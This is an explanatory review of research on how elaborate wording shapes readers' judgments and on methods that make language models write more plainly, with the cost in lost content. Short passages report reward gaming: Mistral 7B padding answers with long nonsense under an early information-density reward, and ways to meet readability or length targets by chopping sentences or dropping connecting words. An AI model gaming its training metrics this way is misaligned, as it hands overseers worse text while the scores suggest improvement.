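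### Nonsense that impressed its audience

The best-known evidence that obscurity impresses people is a lecture from 1973. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly gave an actor the name Dr Fox and an impressive false biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), the lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The actor spoke for an hour and took questions for another half hour. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences, of 11, 11 and 33 people, mostly educators, administrators and mental health professionals. They called the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

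But if the listeners found the lecture clear, they weren't admiring it for being difficult. They may have responded to the actor's charm, credentials or jokes, which a complicated paragraph lacks. The experiment also had no comparison group that heard a sensible lecture or a duller speaker.

According to an abstract quoted in Discover magazine, a later experiment had 207 students watch lectures that varied separately in how much content they covered and how seductive the delivery was. The students then rated the lectures and took a 26-question test. Their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Although seductive delivery distorted the ratings, it also helped students learn more.

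Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students. The students again rated the lecture highly, but when Peer and Babad asked directly whether they had learned anything, the students didn't think they had. The original questionnaire had apparently measured enjoyment, which many people mistook for a belief that the lecture had substance.

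Written nonsense is closer to over-elaboration. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences that sound impressive but mean nothing, and asked people how profound the sentences were. Some people were more inclined than others to find them profound. According to the University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound*, the researchers concluded that a bias towards accepting statements as true may be an important reason.

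This result shows that vague, grand vocabulary can make a sentence seem deep when people read it on its own. It can't show how much the vocabulary adds to that impression, because a meaningless sentence has no plain version for comparison. Readers may also read a mystical-sounding sentence more charitably than an answer about blood pressure, since they expect to supply some of its meaning themselves.

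### Professors who preferred the harder version

Armstrong's own experiment is the strongest evidence for the other side, because it used real content and changed only the style. He first compared the Flesch reading ease of ten management journals with their prestige, as ranked or rated by 20 academics. Journals that were harder to read had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. But *Administrative Science Quarterly* presumably covers more difficult material than *Supervisory Management*, so the subject matter could explain both the higher prestige and the harder prose.

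To rule this out, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four published papers, including one of his own. He made easy versions by cutting unnecessary words, choosing simpler ones and splitting long sentences. For two of the papers, he also reversed these steps to make a harder version. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog index, which approximates the years of education a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

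A text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 14. Thirty-two management professors each read one version of each conclusion and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

| Paper | Easy version: Fog, rating | Original: Fog, rating | Harder version: Fog, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 9.8, 3.2 | 16.0, 3.9 | 21.6, 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 8.3, 3.7 | 15.4, 4.3 | 21.3, 4.1 |
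| Kotler and Connor | 7.6, 3.5 | 14.0, 3.6 | — |
| Parkan and Warren | 10.2, 2.9 | 16.7, 4.6 | — |

The professors rated the easy versions lower for all four papers, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant overall. Most of the professors had refereed articles for journals, so this preference could affect which papers get published. Armstrong calls the support modest, since each average comes from only about 11 to 16 ratings.

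However, both of the harder versions scored slightly below the originals. They should have scored highest if the professors assumed that harder prose meant better research. The results look more like a penalty for writing that is too simple for an academic journal, and Armstrong notes that his easy versions were much easier to read than even the easiest journals. He also chose which words to cut as unnecessary, mainly adverbs and adjectives, and some of them may have made the conclusions sound more careful.

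### Why the results differ

Expertise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The professors marked down simple prose in their own field, while the lawyers preferred it in theirs. Oppenheimer suggests that experts read their field's jargon easily and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. That could explain the professors' response, but not the lawyers'. Untrained readers aren't always the easiest to impress, either. Non-experts gave AI stories higher creativity ratings than experts did, but in the study of literary imitations they praised writing that was easy to follow.

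It matters more whether readers have to use the content. A person who must remember the terms of a contract soon notices that complex wording makes this harder. The professors only had to give an opinion of research they would never need to apply, and the Dr Fox audiences only had to fill in a questionnaire. But the Stanford students also gave only opinions, and they still gave lower ratings to writing with long words.

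Having a plain version for comparison can't be the explanation either, because the students, professors and lawyers all saw only one version of each text. Comparison may still matter for chatbot answers, since people usually rejected jargon when it appeared next to a plain rewrite but not in ordinary preference data.

The results fit together better if readers judge a text against what is normal for its type. Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to make the wording of application essays far more elaborate than usual, and readers rated them lower. Armstrong made some versions of journal prose much simpler than usual and others harder than usual, and both got lower ratings. The dissertation abstract originally had the highest proportion of long words of 25 abstracts, and readers still found the simplified version fairly difficult (4.9 out of 7), so simplifying it probably brought it closer to the average.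 If Adams is right, the lawyers were comparing an absurdly archaic contract with a fairly normal one.

This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, elaborate wording from a chatbot would impress people most where they expect it, as in a research abstract, and put them off in a casual conversation. The explanation also covers only what readers think of a text. In the contract experiments, lawyers were used to legalese and still remembered less of it.

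### Longer AI explanations and misplaced confidence

Chatbot users often have to decide whether to believe an answer they can't check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect that decision. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

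In the main comparison, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, with no reasons. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those without reasons, and most confident in those with long explanations.

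The team then checked whether people gave higher ratings to the answers that were actually correct:

AUC = pairs in which the correct answer got the higher rating / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose someone rates two correct answers 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones 80% and 40%. The correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that was not statistically significant. The long explanations made people more trusting but did not help them spot mistakes.

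For example, in one of the questions, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. When it is prompted to sound sure, its reason is that "velocity is a vector quantity", meaning it has both a size and a direction. When it is prompted to sound unsure, it gives the same fact as a reason for doubt. The fact is true and sounds technical, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the answer.

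The experiment varied the length of the explanations, not the complexity of their wording. A longer explanation may also teach a reader something even if it doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the exam answers, and when they answered the questions with the model's help, they were correct about as often as the model was. People who know the subject might get more from the details. The models are also old, although a newer model's mistakes may be even harder for a layperson to spot.

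*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study compared explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't show whether plainly worded ones would have raised confidence less.

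### Researchers who found AI rewrites clearer

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* tested readers' impressions of AI wording in scientific prose. The researchers had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers on language technology, using prompts that scientists commonly use, such as "Please polish the following text". The rewrites had longer words that people learn later in life.

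Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of originals and rewrites without being told which was which. Two people rated each pair from −2 (strong preference for the rewrite) to 2 (strong preference for the original).

| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 |
| Excitement | −0.25 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 |

The readers tended to find the rewrites clearer, despite their more sophisticated vocabulary. The preference was modest, and for trustworthiness it could have been due to chance. The result doesn't show that the longer words helped, because GPT-3.5 may also have corrected the grammar or improved the order of ideas, and several prompts asked it for clearer or more readable text. Researchers who see "utilize" every day may accept a few longer words if the paragraph is smoother. The team also picked the 200 pairs from those in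 which the two versions differed most, so a typical rewrite might affect readers less.

Nobody tested whether the readers understood the rewrites better or read them faster, and the reading times in the study by Cekini and colleagues were only predictions. The contract experiments show why an impression of clarity isn't enough, since they revealed the harm of complex wording by testing what readers remembered.

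Five of the researchers gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about AI writing, although the overall ratings had favoured it. Most had tried to guess which passages were AI-assisted from clues such as repetitive vocabulary, punctuation and bullet points, but they weren't very sure of their guesses.

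## What makes models write more plainly, and what does it cost?

A one-line instruction can make a model write much more plainly, but models often miss the requested reading level, and their simpler answers tend to leave things out. Training changes how a model writes more thoroughly, but it can also replace one fault with another, because a readability score or word count can improve while the text gets worse.

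### Asking for simpler writing

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 533 health questions of the kind patients ask, such as how to quit smoking. The prompt called for a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 and no medical jargon. Most models missed the grade. Ten of the 12 proprietary models wrote below grade 6 on every type of question, although the paper says models were often too complex. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 4.3 to 5.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote above the target, at 7.7 to 9.4. Medical terms still made up about 2% to 4% of most models' words, which may be hard to avoid in an answer about cholesterol drugs.

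The team also told four open models to write at grade levels 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models' text got harder as the target rose, but it also fell further below the target.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, found the opposite at the higher difficulty levels. They asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages on topics such as marine ecosystems, at five levels of difficulty. By the average of four readability formulas, only 21% to 32% of the passages fell in the intended range. Passages at the two easiest levels were about two to three grades too simple. Those meant for grades 10 to 12 were about six grades too hard, and those at the top two levels were 9 to 12 grades too hard. A passage meant for the first year of university scored above grade 20.

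The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Patients' questions may lead a model to imitate health leaflets, while a request for an advanced passage may lead it to imitate academic prose.

In a stricter test, *Right at My Level* (2026) asked models to rewrite Wikipedia text using only names and words from a particular level of learners' vocabulary. At A1, the beginner level on the European scale, an average of only 42.6% of the words in the English rewrites qualified, compared with 20.2% in the originals. But the prompt also told the models to leave nothing out, and it may be impossible to cover a whole encyclopedia article in a beginner's vocabulary.

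When models simplify, they can lose meaning. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words with several meanings, such as "bat". They counted a definition as complete if the model gave every meaning, asked which one the user wanted, or mentioned that there were others.

| Request | Complete definitions, by model | Grade level, by model |
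|---|---|---|
| An ordinary definition | 69–84% | 8.9–10.8 |
| A definition "in simple language" | 22–44% | 7.2–8.8 |
| An explanation "like I am 5 years old" | 1–16% | 4.0–5.5 |

The missing meanings could have been given in simple words, such as "A bat is also a stick for hitting a ball." When asked for simpler wording, the models seem to have given less content as well. A reminder that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete definitions by 39 percentage points for simple language and 51 points for the child's version. But the same reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's share by 17 points for ordinary definitions.

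Instructions to write plainly can also become less effective during a conversation. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) found that chatbots prompted to use easy language drifted from that target as a conversation went on. This fits Clark and colleagues' suspicion that long exchanges make models' prose harder to read.

### A ban on one mannerism

An instruction can also target a single habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studied the "not this but that" figure, in which a writer rejects one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." The first of those sentences is padding unless a reader needs the correction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used a broader group of such contrasts about 12 times as often as people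 did.

Boggia had three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) write 72 short texts in Italian. Half the prompts included an instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the figure. The table shows how often the figure appeared per 10,000 words.

| Type of text | Ordinary prompt | With the extra line | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
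| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The reduction for promotional texts could be due to chance. For speeches and arguments, the new rates are close to those Boggia found in human writing, about 14 and 12 per 10,000 words. But the new rates are averages across three models. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure, while Haiku only cut its use by about half. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches.

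Boggia argues that models should use the "not X but Y" contrast as often as people do in each kind of writing, because it is useful when it corrects a real misunderstanding. In a separate English test, Claude models used the contrast about twice as often as people in speeches but only a fifth as often in informal answers. Both results are tentative because neither would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Not X, but When* (2026), which studies the Mandarin version, also separates how often models use the contrast from whether it suits the context.

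The human rates are doubtful. Boggia counted the figure of speech with a program that searches for certain word patterns. According to *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026), two people checked the Italian version against 206 passages and reached only fair agreement before settling their differences. Of the cases the program found, 82% in AI text were genuine, but only 17% in human text were. Most of the apparent human uses may therefore be ordinary contrasts, so a model that matches the measured human rate could still overuse the figure of speech.

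### Editing the result

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) had professional writers edit AI prose and sorted the edits into seven categories of fault. One is purple prose, writing so elaborate that it distracts from the story. The writers' labels for it included "overwrought", "ornamental" and "mixed metaphor". They also removed clichés, cut needless exposition, which one writer called "fluff", and added missing transitions.

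One category of edits usually made the text longer, because the writers added details to make it more engaging. Replacing ornate words with plain ones doesn't add such details, and a model that edits its own prose might have to invent them. Invented details are acceptable in a short story but not in a report.

Models can remove a specific mannerism from a finished draft. Boggia had a program choose whichever of six drafts used the "not this but that" construction least, which lowered its average rate from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Having a model rewrite the draft lowered the rate to zero. Boggia didn't measure whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning.

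Zhou and colleagues built an editing process that checks the content as well as the style. A program calculates a passage's grade level and asks the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both. It then calculates how much of the original content remains:

content score = 0.45 × share of names kept + 0.35 × share of numbers kept + 0.20 × share of keywords kept

The program rejects an edit that scores below 0.72 (0.85 in some cases) or doesn't bring the text closer to the target level. This process brought 92.5% to 98.8% of passages into the intended range, usually within two rounds of edits. The comparison with single prompts isn't exact, because the editing started from existing passages.

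The content check can miss major changes in content. An edit that keeps every name and number but loses every keyword scores 0.80, so it could still pass. Zhou and colleagues note that changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass too. They acknowledge that the high success rate is partly circular, because the program keeps asking for edits until its own readability measure reaches the target. Nobody tested whether people found the texts easier to read. The process used roughly 9,000 to 20,000 tokens per passage, depending on the model, for texts of a few hundred words.

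### Changing word choice during writing

A program can also influence each word as the model produces it. One such method, FUDGE, uses a small second model to estimate whether the text will have a desired property, such as being easy to read. It combines this estimate with the main model's own probabilities:

new score of a word = its original probability × estimated chance that the text will be easy

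Suppose the main model gives "utilize" a probability of 60% and "use" 40%. If the second model estimates a 20% chance of an easy text after "utilize" and 90% after "use", multiplying the probabilities gives 12% and 36%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 25% and 75%, so "use" is three times as likely as "utilize".

In the study of chatbots for language learners, FUDGE raised comprehensibility from 39.4% to 83.3% in a human evaluation, and testers rated it nearly as natural-sounding as the best method. The language also didn't become noticeably harder as the conversation went on, probably because FUDGE influences the choice of every word equally, while an instruction at the start has less influence as more text follows it. However, FUDGE requires access to the model's word probabilities, so ordinary chatbot users can't add it.

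### Training a plainer style

Boggia also tried to train the "not this but that" habit out of a small open model. In the first attempt, direct preference optimization on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. The model had learned to tell which answer in a training pair was preferred, but not to write like the preferred answers.

Supervised fine-tuning on the plain answers worked much better, lowering the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia stored the changes in a small add-on to the model's weights, so they could be applied at partial strength.

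| Strength of the add-on | Speeches | Promotional texts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 25% | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 75% | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| Full | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

No single setting of the add-on suits arguments, speeches and promotional texts alike. At 75%, arguments use the rhetorical figure at close to the human rate, but speeches don't use it at all. At 25%, promotional texts use it more than they did without the add-on. Each rate comes from only two prompts with six answers each, so some of these differences may be noise.

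Preference training can work on small datasets. Ellinger and colleagues used the same method with 116 pairs to teach Llama 3.1 8B to give fuller definitions. On words outside the training set, the model's share of complete definitions in simple language rose by 25.5 percentage points. Plain wording and full content can therefore improve together if the training examples have both.

### Correcting the reward model

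Developers can also change what training rewards. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial examples of a fault to the preference data. For jargon, it works in four steps:

1. A language model labels each pair of answers in the existing data, noting whether either contains jargon.
2. The researchers select pairs in which neither answer does.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer with more jargon.
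4. The researchers train the reward model further on these new pairs, in which the original winner beats the jargon-filled answer.

They made 750 such pairs and added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, to keep the new data close to normal conversations. They used a similar procedure for length, vagueness, list formatting and flattery.

Average disagreement with people's choices (miscalibration) fell from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features. For jargon, it fell by 17.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 31 points. When the team trained against jargon, length and vagueness together, the reward models' preference for the jargon-filled answer fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%.

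A model can choose jargon as often as people do but in different cases. Miscalibration on jargon started above 50% and fell by 17 points, so it was still about a third or more. That is higher than it would be if the model always picked the plainer answer.

The training had little effect on a general test of reward models, but miscalibration rose slightly for flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%) and list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%). In the new pairs, jargon appears only in the losing answer, so a reward model could also learn to penalise a technical term even when an expert needs it. The team didn't use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot, so it is unknown how much plainer its answers would be.

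### When the reward has a shortcut

Qiu, Huang and colleagues rewarded readability directly. Their reward fell as an answer's reading level moved away from grade 6 or as the answer used more medical terms, and they added a penalty for trivial replies. Their most effective version lowered the grade level by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%.

The team measured accuracy by having another model answer multiple-choice questions using the health answer as its source. The results below are for questions asking for advice.

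| Qwen 2.5 7B | Grade level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reading-level instruction | 7.9 | 85.5% |
| Instruction to write at grade 6 | 3.6 | 69.8% |
| Training with the readability reward | 5.3 | 75.5% |

Here, training lost less information than a simple instruction, perhaps because the instruction pushed the answers well below the target grade. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite result, with 73.0% accuracy after the instruction and 64.8% after training. In one example, a trained model named statins as a treatment for high cholesterol but replaced the names of several other types of drug with one vague sentence. Many patients wouldn't need those names, but the omission would matter to someone who had been prescribed one of the other drugs.

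*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Evaluators placed 45 of 60 simplified texts at the intended level, but the texts became less similar in meaning to the originals as the target level got easier, especially for scientific texts.

A model can also meet a reading target without simplifying any words. Consider a 24-word sentence with 36 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is:

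0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 11.5

Cutting the sentence into three 8-word pieces lowers the grade to 5.2, below a target of 6. If the cuts remove words like "because" and "although", the reader has to guess how the pieces relate. Tanprasert and Kauchak went further and inserted full stops at random.

Penalising length has a different weakness, which is that it treats filler and useful words the same. At 0.03 points per word, deleting the filler "it is worth noting that" gains 0.15 points, and so does deleting five useful words such as "that" and "of". Once the filler is gone, a model can only get shorter by dropping content or the words that hold a sentence together, so its writing becomes compressed instead of padded. Clark and colleagues' grammar experiment showed that even a small penalty can shift a model towards shorter constructions.

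Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, tried a reward that could discourage compression. The reward depends on how evenly an answer spreads surprisal, the unpredictability of its words. For every three consecutive words, it calculates:

unevenness = |surprisal of word 1 + surprisal of word 3 − 2 × surprisal of word 2|

Surprisals of 2, 4 and 6 bits rise in equal steps, so their unevenness is 0. In the order 4, 2, 6, their unevenness is 6. The full reward favours low unevenness between neighbouring words but allows information to vary more widely over the whole answer, since an answer may move from a greeting to a technical point.

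This can make a small word like "that" worth including. In "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", "that" leads the reader to expect a clause, so "we" is less surprising. After training with this reward, Llama 3 8B gave "that" a probability of 0.50 in this position, compared with 0.43 after SimPO, a standard form of preference training. The two methods scored about equally well on general tests of answer quality.

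The evidence that the new reward makes wording more natural is weaker. Li and Xu tested the optional "that" in 4,748 cases from telephone conversations, using each model's own probabilities to decide whether the word was needed. By this measure, their model chose correctly in 21.5% of cases, compared with 20.2% for SimPO. Most of its errors were unnecessary uses of "that", whereas Clark and colleagues found the opposite habit in leading models. Nobody tested whether readers found the answers easier to read.

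An early form of the reward could also be exploited. It depended only on how evenly information was spread over a whole answer, and Li and Xu explain that long nonsense can make the average spread look more even. Under this reward, the average answer from Mistral 7B grew from 1,500 to 7,221 tokens, and the model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 19.2% to 5.4%.

### What developers say they want

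OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The part of the Model Spec called "Use appropriate style" covers formatting and delivery. OpenAI's summary of an update to the Model Spec gives this part's goal as "clarity and usability", but a published goal doesn't show how much weight clarity has in training.

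In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2. Users had complained that its prose was harder to read than that of earlier models, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes Altman as saying OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into "intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering".

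Altman was describing a decision about priorities, so his statement doesn't show that better coding requires worse prose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 writes more plainly than Opus 5.

### A worked revision

An editor can check what a plainer version loses by listing the original's claims first. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a wordy answer about exercise is a single sentence of 41 words, beginning "While engaging in consistent physical activity". It makes five main claims:

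| Original wording | Claim |
|---|---|
| "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" | The heart and blood vessels may work better. |
| "particularly aerobic exercises like jogging or cycling" | This kind of exercise is especially useful. |
| "at least 30 minutes daily" | This is how much of it to do. |
| "muscular fortification through resistance training" | Resistance training may strengthen muscles. |
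| "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress" | Cortisol, which is linked to stress, may fall noticeably. |

A plainer version could be:

> Regular exercise may help your heart and blood vessels work better, especially if you do something like jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. Resistance training, such as lifting weights, may make your muscles stronger. Exercise may also noticeably lower your level of cortisol, a hormone linked to stress.

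This keeps all five claims and the hedge "may". It drops the word "aerobic", which a reader could use to look up other suitable exercises, so an editor might want to put it back.

The rewrite also depends on two assumptions, because the original is unclear. "While engaging in" literally means that the benefits come during exercise, but in the rewrite they come from exercising regularly. The original also seems to include resistance training in a routine of mostly jogging or cycling, while in the rewrite it is a separate activity. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but only the original writer could confirm them.

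Bharadwaj and colleagues' short answer, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress," is plainer partly because it says less. It leaves out which exercise to do and for how long, drops the "may", and turns a fall in one hormone into a broader claim about stress. It may still be enough for someone who just wants a list of benefits.

The longer rewrite raises the Flesch reading ease score from −47.3 to 54.2. It has 52 words, 11 more than the inflated original, so a length penalty would favour the original.
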